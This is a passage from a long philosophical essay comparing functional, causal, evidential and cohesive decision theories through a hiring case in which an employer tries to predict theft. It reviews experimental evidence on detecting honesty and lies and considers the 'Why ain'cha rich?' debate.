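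Very good predictors can also fail if the agent is cleverer than they are. Suppose an employer tests applicants by leaving a wallet where they will find it. An applicant who recognises the test can return the wallet and steal the goods a week later. Her best policy is to be honest only when someone is testing her. The employer can prevent this only by making the test indistinguishable from the job.

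### Whether two minds run the same algorithm

FDT requires a way to tell when the employer's forecast and the worker's decision come from the same function. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the foreign sign means what ours does, the two machines run different algorithms. If it marks a positive number, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Both descriptions fit the same physical facts, so he concludes that whether the machines run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret them. Whether the worker should steal would then depend on an arbitrary interpretation of what goes on in the employer's head.

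A looser standard also causes trouble, because with enough freedom in matching physical states to steps of a computation, very many things will count as running the worker's algorithm. In MacAskill's example, if part of the American economy happened to match the worker's decision procedure, she would have to consider how her honesty would change the economy.

Pragmatic FDT requires only an equivalence that someone can build and test, rather than a deep fact about sameness. For practical purposes, it is enough that a fixed rule translates the foreign calculator's answers into ours. The match may be partial. For example, two thermostats from rival makers both switch the heating on below the set temperature, though they share no parts. To test a supposed match, one gives both processes a wide range of inputs and looks for a case where the match fails. Nobody has described a match between the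 economy and a person's brain that the person could use.

A reader of *Functional Decision Theory*, the critical post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gave a more theoretical reply. The reader thought that the two calculators count as running the same algorithm, with different labels, under the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation.

One could test whether an employer's forecasts respond to applicants' policies or to their schooling by comparing applicants from the same school who have different policies. If he forecasts different behaviour for them, he is responding to their policies. This is a sensible test, but a causal theorist would use the same one to find out whether an applicant's policy affects the forecast. Once the applicant has the job, the causal theorist will say that the effect is in the past, and no further testing will settle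 whether she should still follow the policy.

MacAskill also complains that FDT's advice changes too suddenly. Suppose the employer hires by school, so under FDT the worker should steal. Then he employs a clerk who looks up her school, infers that she will be honest, and recommends her. The same people get jobs, but the clerk is making a prediction, so presumably she should now work. If a dim clerk doesn't count as a predictor and a bright one does, then at some point a tiny increase in the clerk's intelligence makes theft irrational. A defender of pragmatic FDT can answer that she has no reason to work if the clerk, however bright, goes only by her school. She has a reason when the clerk's forecast would have been different had her policy been different, though FDT's critics doubt that this condition makes sense.

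### Supposing that the procedure had a different output

Suppose the worker's decision function in fact outputs "steal". To assess honesty, she has to suppose that it outputs "work" instead. But a mathematical function cannot have a different output, so this is like supposing that 6288 plus 1048 is not 7336. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that we have no good account of how to reason from such suppositions. Mathematicians do make them, but only to derive a contradiction, as in the proof that there is no largest prime. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the worker could conclude both that the employer hires her and that he doesn't.

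MacAskill adds that if arithmetic were different, the laws of nature would be too, so there might be no atoms and therefore no employers. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the problem is unresolved. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they cannot treat it as a detail, because the theory relies on such a supposition for every recommendation it makes. He also points out that most predictors don't run the agent's own algorithm, so she has to work out how an impossible change to one function would alter another.

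It is also unclear how much she should hold fixed when she supposes that her procedure gives "work" in this job. She could suppose that it still gives "steal" in a job where nobody can judge her, or that this output changes too. If it changes, Schwarz observes, FDT may recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation. The supposition can also extend to other people, since they may follow FDT too. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He values his existence, so FDT recommends that he have children even though they would make him miserable.

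One repair is to ask how well the worker would expect to do if she learned that her procedure's output was "work". This uses ordinary conditional probabilities and avoids impossible suppositions, but Bentham's Bulldog argues that it turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. Suppose that 90 per cent of honest applicants and 10 per cent of dishonest ones went to the trusted school, and that the employer hires by school alone. By this test, honesty is worth 54 and theft 30, the same as if the employer could read policies with 90 per cent accuracy. The worker would then do the job honestly because honest people tend to have gone to good schools. Followers of FDT reject that reasoning when they smoke in the lesion case.

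Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't have the agent suppose instead that she is the kind of person who works in this situation. Such people exist, so she isn't supposing anything impossible, and it is fairly clear how a perceptive employer treats them. This seems the most promising repair for the hiring case, though it brings FDT close to Fisher's theory. The worker must also still decide whether to suppose that she went to a different school as part of being such a person.

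Pragmatic FDT avoids the impossible suppositions by restricting what the agent may infer. She supposes that her policy is different, along with anything she has good evidence matches it, then works out the effects and infers nothing further. Programmers do something similar when they ask what would happen if a subroutine returned a different value, and trace every place where the program uses it. This works well if the predictor is running a copy of the agent's code, but it is much less clear what to trace when the predictor is an employer with a vague good feeling about an applicant.

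### The Bomb case

In his best-known objection, MacAskill grants that FDT gives clear advice but claims that the advice is terrible. In his example, someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, but nothing there if it took Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The chooser is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

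Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. A follower of FDT takes Left, even though she is looking at the bomb. She reasons that if her procedure outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly took Left too, so the predictor put no bomb in the box and she saves $100.

MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule that any decision theory should respect. Under this rule, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, someone who knows for certain what each of her options will bring should take the best one. The honest worker also breaks the rule, because she works even though she knows that stealing would bring her 300 and working only 60. Anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs without exception must therefore say that a selfish worker should steal.

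Defenders of FDT reply that a good policy can still lead to a rare loss. Someone whose policy is to take Left saves the $100 she would almost always pay if her policy were to take Right, and her chance of burning to death is one in a trillion trillion. People accept far greater risks to save less than $100, for example by driving across town to a cheaper shop. Demski adds that a decision problem should come with an account of how people get into it, and that we should judge a policy by the chances in that account, a standard by which taking Left does very well.

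The proposer of pragmatic FDT compares the predictor to a criminal who encrypts a company's files and demands $100. Attacks cost the criminal something, so he attacks only companies that he predicts will pay. He will almost never attack a company known never to pay, but in the rare case that he does, the company will lose its files over $100. On this comparison, Bomb is the old game theory problem of whether to stand by a threat or promise that is no longer useful. The comparison makes taking Left easier to understand, but it does not help the woman in front of the bomb, who can see that her policy has failed.

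One reader pointed out that MacAskill does not specify what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb in Left, she would have taken Left. Someone who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made its one mistake, and an updateless agent can adopt the policy of taking Left if it is empty and Right otherwise. The objection works only if the simulated person also saw a bomb.

Bomb is harder for FDT than the hiring case. The woman who takes Left dies because the predictor was wrong about her, and she gains nothing from her policy. The honest worker gives up 240 after the employer predicts her choice correctly, but she still ends with 60 that she would not otherwise have had. One could consistently tell the worker to work and the woman to pay the $100. Gauthier's later test gives these answers, because carrying out the plan leaves the worker better off than if she had never adopted it,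 but leaves the woman dead. FDT cannot give both answers, because its followers judge a policy by its prospects at the outset, and those of taking Left were excellent.

### Reading FDT as a theory of commitment

Another proposal from July 2026, the "great commitment" described earlier, keeps FDT's advice but drops the claim that following it is always rational. It invites people to commit to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. On this reading, decision theorists study which acts are rational, while followers of FDT have been studying which acts one should commit to in advance, including some that will be irrational when the time comes. A person who has made the commitment takes Left out of loyalty to her past self, and she may well wish she had never committed.

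On this view, the worker does the job because, before she applied, she would have wanted to be committed to doing it. She no longer needs to believe that her choice now determines what the employer concluded last week. The problem of impossible suppositions also shrinks, because if she made the commitment before the interview, how the employer would have responded without it is an ordinary causal question.

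Someone who reads FDT as a theory of commitment concedes a great deal to the causal theorist. Both think the applicant should bind herself, and both accept that theft is rational once she has the job. This position is very close to Parfit's "rational irrationality". It is still distinctive in how much the commitment covers, since it applies to jobs and predictors the applicant had never thought about when she made it.

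The concession raises a problem about a worker who never made any commitment. Suppose a lifelong follower of CDT gets the job because the employer misjudged her, and she reads about FDT on her first morning. Yudkowsky and Soares would tell her to do the work, since in their view an agent can adopt the best predisposition on the spot. On the commitment reading, she has no past promise to keep. Committing now would cost her 240 and could improve only her dealings with later employers, and the hiring case has no later employers.

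### Doing as one would have bound oneself to do

A similar idea appeared in academic philosophy well before FDT was named. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) responds to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who argued that some disasters befall followers of standard decision theory only because they cannot bind themselves, so these disasters are not evidence against the theory. Meacham objects that this only shows that the followers would have been all right in a different situation, one where they could bind themselves. The defense would be fair if no theory could help people who cannot bind themselves, but he constructs one that can.

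He calls it cohesive decision theory, and it tells a person to do what she would have bound herself to do, had she been able to. More exactly, let a strategy be a rule that picks an act for every decision she might face. The value of a strategy S is

Σ P₀(w given S) × U₀(w),

where w runs over the possible ways the world might be, and P₀ and U₀ are her initial probabilities and utilities, before she learned anything about her situation. She should perform whichever act the best strategy picks out. The theory has a causal and an evidential version, depending on how one reads "given S".

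The worker's best strategy is to do the job if she initially thought employers were likely enough to detect thieves, which again means a probability above 5/6, with accuracy measured as before. She does not need willpower, a plan or an earlier resolution, so the theory also covers the woman who got the job by luck. It also helps when the prediction uses old information. If a testing firm profiled her a year ago, a follower of CDT sees no point in binding herself today, whereas a follower of cohesive decision theory asks what she would have bound herself to before the firm examined her. The causal version still does not help her if someone made the prediction before she was born, because no binding of hers could have affected it.

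People have asked Meacham why it is reasonable for someone to act on her initial probabilities when she now has better ones. He replies that if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, the question assumes that standard decision theory is right. Treating the initial probabilities as whatever the person first happened to believe seems arbitrary, so he prefers the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. But the worker's honesty depends on her initial probabilities about how perceptive employers are, and it is hard to say what those should be without evidence.

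Meacham concedes less to the causal theorist than the commitment reading does. He agrees about which bindings are worth having, and in the causal version of his view he also counts their benefits in the same way. But he thinks that a worker who could not bind herself should still do the work, and that a theory is worse if it implies that she should steal.

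## How well employers can tell who will steal

Gauthier's constrained maximiser, the follower of FDT and the causal applicant who binds herself all benefit from honesty only if employers can detect it. With the payoffs in the hiring case, honesty is the better policy if the employer judges applicants' honesty correctly more than five times in six. But this assumes that he hires the applicants who seem honest, and whether he should depends on how many applicants are honest.

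### The employer's calculation

Suppose a share h of applicants is honest, and the employer classifies both honest and dishonest applicants correctly with probability a. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who seems honest really is honest is

ha / [ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)].

The employer should hire an applicant who seems honest only if the probability that she is honest is above 6/7. If half of all applicants are honest, this probability equals his accuracy, a, so he hires no one unless his accuracy is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. At 90 per cent, he hires those who seem honest. An honest applicant then expects 0.9 × 60 = 54, and a thief expects 0.1 × 300 = 30.

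Now suppose that nine applicants in ten are honest and the employer judges only 80 per cent of applicants correctly. Out of 100 applicants, 72 of the 90 honest ones seem honest, and so do 2 of the 10 thieves. He is right to hire those who seem honest, since 72 of the 74, about 97 per cent, are. Of the 26 who seem dishonest, 18 are honest, but that is only 69 per cent, too few to justify the risk of hiring them. His policy works well for him, earning 72 × 50 − 2 × 300 = 3,000. Yet a thief still expects more than an honest applicant, 0.2 × 300 = 60 against 0.8 × 60 = 48.

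| Share of honest applicants | Accuracy | Whom the employer hires | Honest applicant expects | Thief expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | Those who seem honest | 54 | 30 |
| 90% | 55% | Everybody | 60 | 300 |
| 90% | 80% | Those who seem honest | 48 | 60 |
| 90% | 90% | Those who seem honest | 54 | 30 |

Whether a thief does worse than an honest applicant therefore depends on both the employer's accuracy and how common honesty is. If honest people are scarce, only a very accurate employer can hire at a profit, and he will catch most thieves. With these payoffs, if fewer than 6 in 11 applicants are honest, any employer accurate enough to hire at a profit is also accurate enough to make honesty the better policy. When honest people are common, a much less accurate employer can still make a profit, and thieves can do better than honest applicants.

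Real judges are often better at recognising honest people than dishonest ones, or the reverse. In that case, an applicant does better by being honest if an honest person is more than 5 times as likely to pass as a thief. The employer multiplies the ratio of these two probabilities by the number of honest applicants per dishonest one, and hires those who pass if the result is above 6.

### Predicting a partner's choice

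Frank's model of conscience depends on people being able to recognise honesty in others. He and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this ability with a game they describe in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993). Students met in groups of three and got to know each other. Each then went to a separate room and played a single Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection $1 each. A student who defected against a cooperator got $3, and the cooperator got nothing. The researchers added a random sum to every payment so that nobody could work out what the others had done.

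In the experiment on prediction, 99 students talked for 30 minutes, knowing that the game would follow, and could make promises that nobody could enforce. They then made 198 predictions about their partners' choices and did better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and pooled the results with those of this experiment and two others. They found no ability to predict in their first study, which had 60 participants, but did find it in their other two.

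Across the six studies, the odds that someone predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner was a cooperator as when the partner was a defector (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). If people recognise cooperators and defectors with equal accuracy a, this odds ratio equals (a/(1 − a))², so their accuracy is about 60 per cent. The hiring case needs 83 per cent, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 25. Even without the assumption of equal accuracy, the predictions are not accurate enough for the hiring case, because the ratio that matters to the applicant must be above 5 and can never be higher than the odds ratio.

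Sparks and colleagues left out players who had told their partners that they would defect, since everyone believed them. That makes the result more relevant to hiring, because a worker who plans to steal won't tell the employer. But the smaller stakes in these studies limit its relevance. Depending on the study, defecting against a cooperator paid the students between 1.5 and 1.8 times as much as cooperating with one, whereas theft pays the worker five times as much as honest work. Some people who would pass up an extra dollar or two would presumably take the 240.

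Promises are worthless in the hiring case, but students in the study by Frank and colleagues defected less often when they were allowed to make them. Economics students defected in 28.6 per cent of their choices with promises and 71.8 per cent without, and other students in 25.9 per cent with promises and 47.3 per cent without. Most of these students evidently did not choose as the selfish applicant does, so an employer of ordinary people might gain more by asking applicants for a promise than by studying their faces. He would still lose 37.5 per hire if a quarter of his workers stole, and the students who could make promises defected in slightly more than a quarter of their choices.

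People do worse when they don't know what they are supposed to be predicting. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes, and only afterwards told them that they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The students cooperated in 66 per cent of their choices but could not tell which of their partners would defect, even though nobody had a reason to put on a show during the chat. Manson and colleagues suggest that players who know about the game and can discuss it are trying to spot liars. A job interview is more like that situation, because both sides know what is at stake.

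A thief may also try harder than an honest applicant to make a good impression. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes an evolutionary arms race between reading other people's intentions and manipulating them, in which either ability could gain the advantage. Manipulation might gain it because defectors get the higher payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the hiring case, a thief likewise has more to gain from seeming honest (300) than an honest applicant does (60).

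In the Ethical Systems interview, Frank advises companies to spend at least as much effort on the character of prospective employees as on their talent. His favourite example is about old friends, but the six studies contain only a little evidence about people who already knew each other. In one study, such people predicted each other's choices perfectly. In another, they were right 70 per cent of the time, which is below the 74.5 per cent expected by chance. Both groups were small, so it remains unclear whether a friend's reference is better evidence than a stranger's impression.

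### Catching the lie

A selfish follower of CDT lies when she promises to work, so an employer who could detect every lie would need no other test for her. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people tried to tell strangers' lies from truths without training or special equipment. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, correctly classifying 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies.

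Lies passed as true 53 per cent of the time, and truthful statements passed only 1.15 times as often. If half of applicants were honest and an employer judged them this well, an applicant who seemed truthful in the interview would raise his confidence that the applicant was honest from 50 per cent to about 54 per cent, short of the 86 per cent he needs to hire.

An employer has little reason to expect to find an unusually gifted interviewer. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports on a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo of how well individual judges detect lies. The best scored about 75 per cent, but the luckiest guesser in a group that size would do at least as well. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

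Many of the lies in this research were trivial, but higher stakes may not make a would-be thief easier to tell from an honest applicant. Bond and DePaulo found that people look deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, and they suspect this happens even to people telling the truth. An honest applicant who badly wants the job may therefore look like a liar.

Outside the hiring case, catching lies is also not enough to identify who will steal. An applicant may sincerely intend to work, then change her mind when she is alone with the goods. A perfect lie detector would not have detected anything at the interview, because she told no lie. A causal theorist would say that she failed to think ahead, but employers have to deal with people like her too.

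### Split or steal

In the last round of *Golden Balls*, a British television show broadcast from 2007 to 2009, two contestants talked briefly and then each secretly chose to split or steal a prize that averaged over £13,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Nearly all contestants said they would split, but 46 per cent of them stole.

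Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed each of 456 people 20 clips of these conversations and paid them for accurate predictions. The predictions were right 54.1 per cent of the time. Another 159 people learned after each guess what the contestant had done, and their predictions were no better. An employer might therefore learn little from experience, even if he discovered every theft.

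The researchers also trained an algorithm on the contestants' facial expressions, voices and words. It classified 65.6 per cent of new contestants correctly, and 74 per cent of its most extreme predictions were right. An employer could hire only the few applicants with the best scores, but even 74 per cent is well short of the confidence he needs.

Some clues help an employer predict who will steal but give an applicant no reason to be honest. Contestants above the median age were 30 per cent less likely to steal than younger ones. An employer who favoured older applicants would therefore hire fewer thieves, but a worker is the same age whether she plans to steal or not. A follower of FDT would ignore the accuracy an employer gains from her age when deciding whether to steal, as she would if he judged her by her school.

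Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, asked people how likely contestants in a televised Prisoner's Dilemma were to cooperate. On average, they rated cooperators 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate than defectors. This is evidence of some ability to predict cooperation, but we can't convert an average gap into an accuracy for the hiring case without knowing how many cooperators and how many defectors would have been rated above a given threshold.

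Employers can also be wrong about how common honesty is. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, people who had at most a few seconds to judge each player predicted that 58.7 per cent would cooperate in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but 74.5 per cent did. An employer who made the same mistake about applicants would think he had to be 81 per cent accurate before hiring anyone, when 67 per cent would be enough. If he were 75 per cent accurate, he would turn away honest workers he could have hired at a profit. The players that Sparks and colleagues studied expected too much cooperation, and an employer who does the same may hire when he should not.

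### Testing for an honest character

An employer can look for signs of a lasting trait instead of signs of a lie, and the easiest place to look is the applicant's face. Slepian and Ames (2016) describe a long dispute about whether untrustworthy people look untrustworthy. One view is that they do. The other is that people agree about who looks untrustworthy, but their impressions don't predict who is. If the second view is right, a second interviewer's independent distrust of an applicant's face gives the employer no further reason to reject her.

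Integrity tests are more systematic questionnaires that ask applicants about their attitudes to theft, past misconduct, or personality traits such as conscientiousness. In *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993) combined 665 correlations between test scores and later behaviour. They estimated a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance, and concluded that the tests also predict theft and other misconduct.

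Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues worried that much of this evidence came from the companies that sell the tests. In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012), they used 104 studies that met professional standards and found a correlation of only 0.15 between test scores and job performance. The correlation was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others. For misconduct, it was 0.32 overall, 0.42 when workers reported their own misconduct, and 0.15 when the researchers used employers' records. Ones and her colleagues replied that the tests predict both performance and misconduct well, and the two sides disagreed about which studies belonged in the analysis.

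The gap between self-reports and records is hard to interpret. Someone who admits to bad behaviour on a test may also be more willing to admit to it later, which would inflate the correlation between test scores and self-reported misconduct. But records include only the misconduct that employers discovered, so a real connection with test scores may not show up in them. The hiring case is about theft that an employer cannot prevent or punish, and employers' records are a poor measure of such theft.

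If half of all applicants are honest and half pass the test, a correlation of r between passing and being honest means the test is right (1 + r)/2 of the time. A correlation of 0.32 then gives an accuracy of 66 per cent. The hiring case needs 83 per cent, which would take a correlation of 0.67. This conversion is only illustrative, because the studies measured degrees of misconduct, not whether someone would steal when given one good chance.

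The table shows what applicants could expect if employers had the accuracy found in each body of evidence and hired everyone who seemed honest.

| Evidence | What it measures | Accuracy | Honest applicant expects | Thief expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six studies pooled by Sparks and colleagues | A partner's later choice | About 60% | 36 | 120 |
| Bond and DePaulo | Whether a stranger is lying | 61% for truths, 47% for lies | 37 | 159 |
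| Viewers of *Golden Balls* | A contestant's later choice | 54% | 32 | 138 |
| Algorithm for *Golden Balls* | A contestant's later choice | 66% | 39 | 103 |
| Integrity tests, at a correlation of 0.32 | A trait, compared with later misconduct | About 66% | 40 | 102 |
| Needed for honesty to pay | Whether the worker will steal | 83% | 50 | 50 |

An employer could combine several of these methods. If an interview and a test were each 66 per cent accurate and their errors were unrelated, an honest applicant would be about 3.8 times as likely as a thief to pass both. A third, equally accurate method would raise the ratio above 5. But the errors are probably related, since a good liar may do well both in an interview and on a questionnaire. Each added method also excludes more honest people. Even if the errors were unrelated, only 29 per cent of honest applicants would pass all three.

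### Whether such problems are normal

Soares argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that cases like this are common, even though perfect predictors do not exist. He calls a problem Newcomblike when information about what someone will decide has leaked into the environment and others act on it. People form first impressions almost at once, read facial expressions that nobody fully controls, and get to know each other before they choose an employee, a roommate or a business partner. Soares thinks the information need not be accurate, but it must be correlated with what the person eventually does, in such a way that she would have leaked something different if she had been going to act differently.

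Soares mentions two unreliable acquaintances who can't hold down a job and blame bad luck. Each thinks he is doing the best thing available whenever he lets someone down, and neither can seem reliable while acting like this. Soares thinks both would benefit from becoming trustworthy.

The experiments support part of this. People reveal some information about their choices even when they have a motive to hide it, and others can sometimes detect it. Such a correlation is enough to make a problem Newcomblike in Soares's sense, but it doesn't show that the agent does better by being honest. That depends on whether employers can predict theft accurately enough to outweigh what the agent could gain by stealing.

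In Newcomb's problem with the usual amounts, taking one box is the better policy even if the predictor is right only 54 per cent of the time, which is about how accurate viewers of a game show are. That accuracy is far too low in the hiring case. Even if an employer is right 60 per cent of the time, honesty is the better policy only if dishonesty pays less than one and a half times as much as honest work. A worker who gets 60 by working honestly would do better to be honest if she could get 80 by slacking, but not if she could get 300 by stealing. So Soares may well be right about many small temptations in everyday life, where people gain little by being unpleasant or unreliable and lose a lot by seeming so. He allows that in many situations leaks affect the payoffs too little to make a difference.

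The other half of his condition, that a different decision would have leaked different information, is harder to check. The experiments compare people who made different choices, but those people also differ in other ways. A direct test would have to change what a person was going to do, leave everything else about her the same, and see whether observers noticed.

Some evidence also counts against the channels that Soares emphasises. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy played the *Golden Balls* clips without sound, viewers did no better than chance, so whatever they had picked up came mostly from what they heard. Manson and colleagues tested four gestures that earlier research had linked to defection, such as crossing one's arms and touching one's face, and none predicted it. However, contestants who stole looked angrier, sadder and more disgusted on average than those who split. Faces may therefore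 reveal more than people notice, and an employer with better software could better predict who will steal.

Soares also lists reputation as one way people learn how others decide. A long record of honest work is probably better evidence than half an hour's conversation, and it may be how most employers avoid thieves. But the employer in the hiring case can't use it to tell who will steal, because a selfish worker who expected to need references would also have worked honestly. Until her last job, her record would look the same as that of a worker with a conscience.

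## Whether to judge a decision theory by acts or by the treatment it earns

If employers judge applicants accurately enough, honest applicants end up richer on average than dishonest ones. Perceptive employers hire followers of FDT, who will do the work, and turn away selfish followers of CDT. Critics of CDT therefore prefer FDT, because a decision theory is supposed to help people get what they want and FDT's followers get more of it.

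Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after a taunt from people who take one box in Newcomb's problem to people who take both. In Meacham's cautious version, if we expect the followers of one theory to be generally richer than the followers of another, we have some reason to favour the first.

### Who is richer than whom

Suppose 100 honest applicants and 100 thieves look for work. Employers classify 90 per cent of each group correctly and hire those who seem honest.

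| | Honest applicants | Thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Get the job | 90, with 60 each | 10, with 300 each |
| Do not get the job | 10, with 0 each | 90, with 0 each |
| Average for all 100 | 54 | 30 |
| Average for those with jobs | 60 | 300 |

Critics of CDT and causal theorists accept the same figures but compare different groups. The critics compare everyone who applied, and find that honest applicants average 54 while those who would steal average 30. Causal theorists compare people in the same position. Among those with jobs, thieves end up with 240 more than honest workers, and among those without jobs, everyone gets nothing.

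Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, defends the causal theorists' comparison for Newcomb's problem. He replies that people who take both boxes "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because the million was not there when they chose. A thief the employer has turned away can say the same about the wage.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) quotes a similar reply from the philosopher James Joyce. In Joyce's dialogue, Rachel took the extra $1,000, while Irene refused it and is a millionaire. Rachel admits to Irene that she would have been better off as the kind of person who refuses. But she is only wishing for Irene's options, and she still thinks that both kinds of people should take the $1,000.

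The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper objected to the argument from wealth by imagining a million people who look into the first box before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Ten thousand find a million dollars there, and only 100 of those also take the $1,000. By the argument from wealth, someone who has found the million should leave the $1,000, because people disposed to leave it tend to become millionaires. Gibbard and Harper thought this absurd. Evidential theorists would take the $1,000 too, so they can't use the argument against CDT here, or in the hiring case, without also condemning their own theory.

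Yudkowsky answers that Gibbard and Harper are relying on how foolish the decision looks and ignoring how well it turns out for people who make it. He thinks we could never accept a new theory if we tested it by whether its advice seems sensible to followers of the old one. But the causal theorist also cares about results, and she thinks the honest worker's decision turns out badly because it costs the worker 240.

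Comparing everyone who makes one choice with everyone who makes the other is sometimes clearly a mistake, as Yudkowsky accepts. In one of his examples, 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, against 10 per cent of those who don't, but a gene causes both the abscesses and the urge to chew. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, against 99 per cent of non-chewers. Among people without it, 8 per cent of chewers die, against 11 per cent of non-chewers. People should therefore chew gum, because it lowers the risk of death whether or not they have the gene, even though chewers as a group die far more often.

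The gum figures have the same pattern as the hiring figures, so we cannot tell from the averages alone which comparison is right. Critics of CDT need a reason to treat getting a job differently from having a gene, and theirs is that the employer responds to what the applicant would do, whereas her genes do not.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Bentham's Bulldog uses the smoking lesion case against FDT. Followers of EDT smoke less and are healthier on average, although smoking does no harm in this case. Defenders of FDT therefore can't simply say that the best theory is the one whose followers do best.

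### Varying the act or varying the theory

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats decision problems as imaginary experiments, like a medical trial in which some patients get a medicine, others don't, and everything else is kept the same. Greene thinks the two sides disagree about what the experimenter should vary.

Suppose an experimenter takes people who already have the job and makes half of them work and half of them steal. The thieves end up 240 better off. Suppose instead that he gives applicants different decision theories before any employer sees them. If employers are right 90 per cent of the time, applicants whose theory leads them to work average 54, and the others average 30. Both experiments measure effects, so Greene thinks one can favour honest work without abandoning causal reasoning. In the smoking case, the two experiments give the same result, because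 neither quitting nor adopting a theory that advises quitting would prevent the lesion.

Greene prefers to vary the theory. He finds it odd that more rational people should do worse than less rational people when all have the same goals and abilities, accurate beliefs and equal luck. He thinks that anyone who prefers to vary the act should accept this result without complaining that the predictor rewards irrationality. The employer in the hiring case rewards expected honest work, and would do so whether or not honest work was rational.

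His experiment supports FDT less than it might seem to. If an expert had forecast the worker's conduct before she was born, giving her a different theory could not change the forecast. To change it, the experimenter would have to vary whatever produced her, which Greene calls an "agent generator", and he thinks this would not test her rationality. A follower of FDT would still do the work if the forecast matched her policy closely enough.

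Greene clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. A worker alone with the goods can still choose whether to steal, but not which theory she brought to the interview, so a causal theorist will say that only the experiment on acts bears on her decision. Bales likewise argues in *Richness and rationality* that the argument from wealth ends in deadlock.

### Whether the case is rigged

Gibbard and Harper concluded that if a good predictor richly rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. If the employer is such a predictor, CDT's followers lose out because the hiring problem is set up to penalize rational people.

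Yudkowsky agrees that some cases are rigged. A predictor might hate followers of a certain theory and leave their boxes empty whatever they would choose, which would show nothing about the theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that one can invent such a case against any theory, so no theory can make its followers richest in every case.

Yudkowsky calls a problem "decision-determined" if the only thing about the agent that affects the outcome is what she decides in the choices she faces in that problem. The hiring case is decision-determined if the employer cares only about whether she will work, and not about her reasons or the name of her theory. He would then hire someone who does the work because she always picks whichever option comes last in the alphabet.

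The employer also does not need an opinion about rationality. Yudkowsky makes this point about Parfit's stranded traveller. He imagines a selfish driver who spends $20 on food and petrol to earn a $100 reward. The driver can treat travellers as black boxes, some of which produce $100 when he takes them out of the desert. The employer can likewise treat applicants as black boxes that produce either a gain of 50 or a loss of 300.

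A causal theorist could insist on a stricter standard, under which a problem is fair only if people respond to what the agent has already done. Yudkowsky grants that nobody does better than a CDT agent in such problems. The employer is unfair by this standard, since he turns the agent away for a theft she never commits. But people constantly decide whom to trust by guessing what others will do, and Yudkowsky sees no point in objecting "that real life is unfair".

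Real interviews don't quite pass his own test either. He concedes that some people blush more easily than others and that people can be wrong about whether they are trustworthy, so an honest applicant may lose the job because she looks shifty.

Bentham's Bulldog denies that appealing to fairness helps FDT. If a government tortured everyone who believed FDT, the theory's followers would do badly. Defenders can exclude that case as unfair because the government punishes people for a belief, whatever they decide. He replies that they are then claiming only that FDT does best by the kind of reward its followers think relevant. Followers of CDT and EDT can say the same about their own theories.

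This seems right as an objection to using wealth as a neutral test, but it doesn't make the employer comparable to the torturer. The employer has a reason to care what the worker will do with his goods, and the worker could satisfy him without changing her beliefs about decision theory.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz's case, Newcomb's Revenge, is harder to exclude. A demon rewards people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem, so they leave with $1,001,000, while people who would take one box leave with $1,000. Schwarz thinks this is no less fair than the original, because in each case a demon favours people with a certain disposition.

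The case passes Greene's test of fairness, which rules out only rewards that depend on the agent's decision theory, but it fails Yudkowsky's because the demon asks about a choice the agent may never face.

Suppose she faces both problems, and both predictors are always right. If she takes one box in the original, she gets $1,000,000 there and $1,000 in the Revenge. If she takes both, she gets $1,000 in the original and $1,001,000 in the Revenge, which leaves her $1,000 better off. A follower of FDT who knew that both problems were coming would therefore take both boxes each time. She would do the same if she thought in advance that she was equally likely to face either one. She takes one box only if she thinks the original is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge, and that choice leaves her worse off only if she is wrong about the odds or unlucky.

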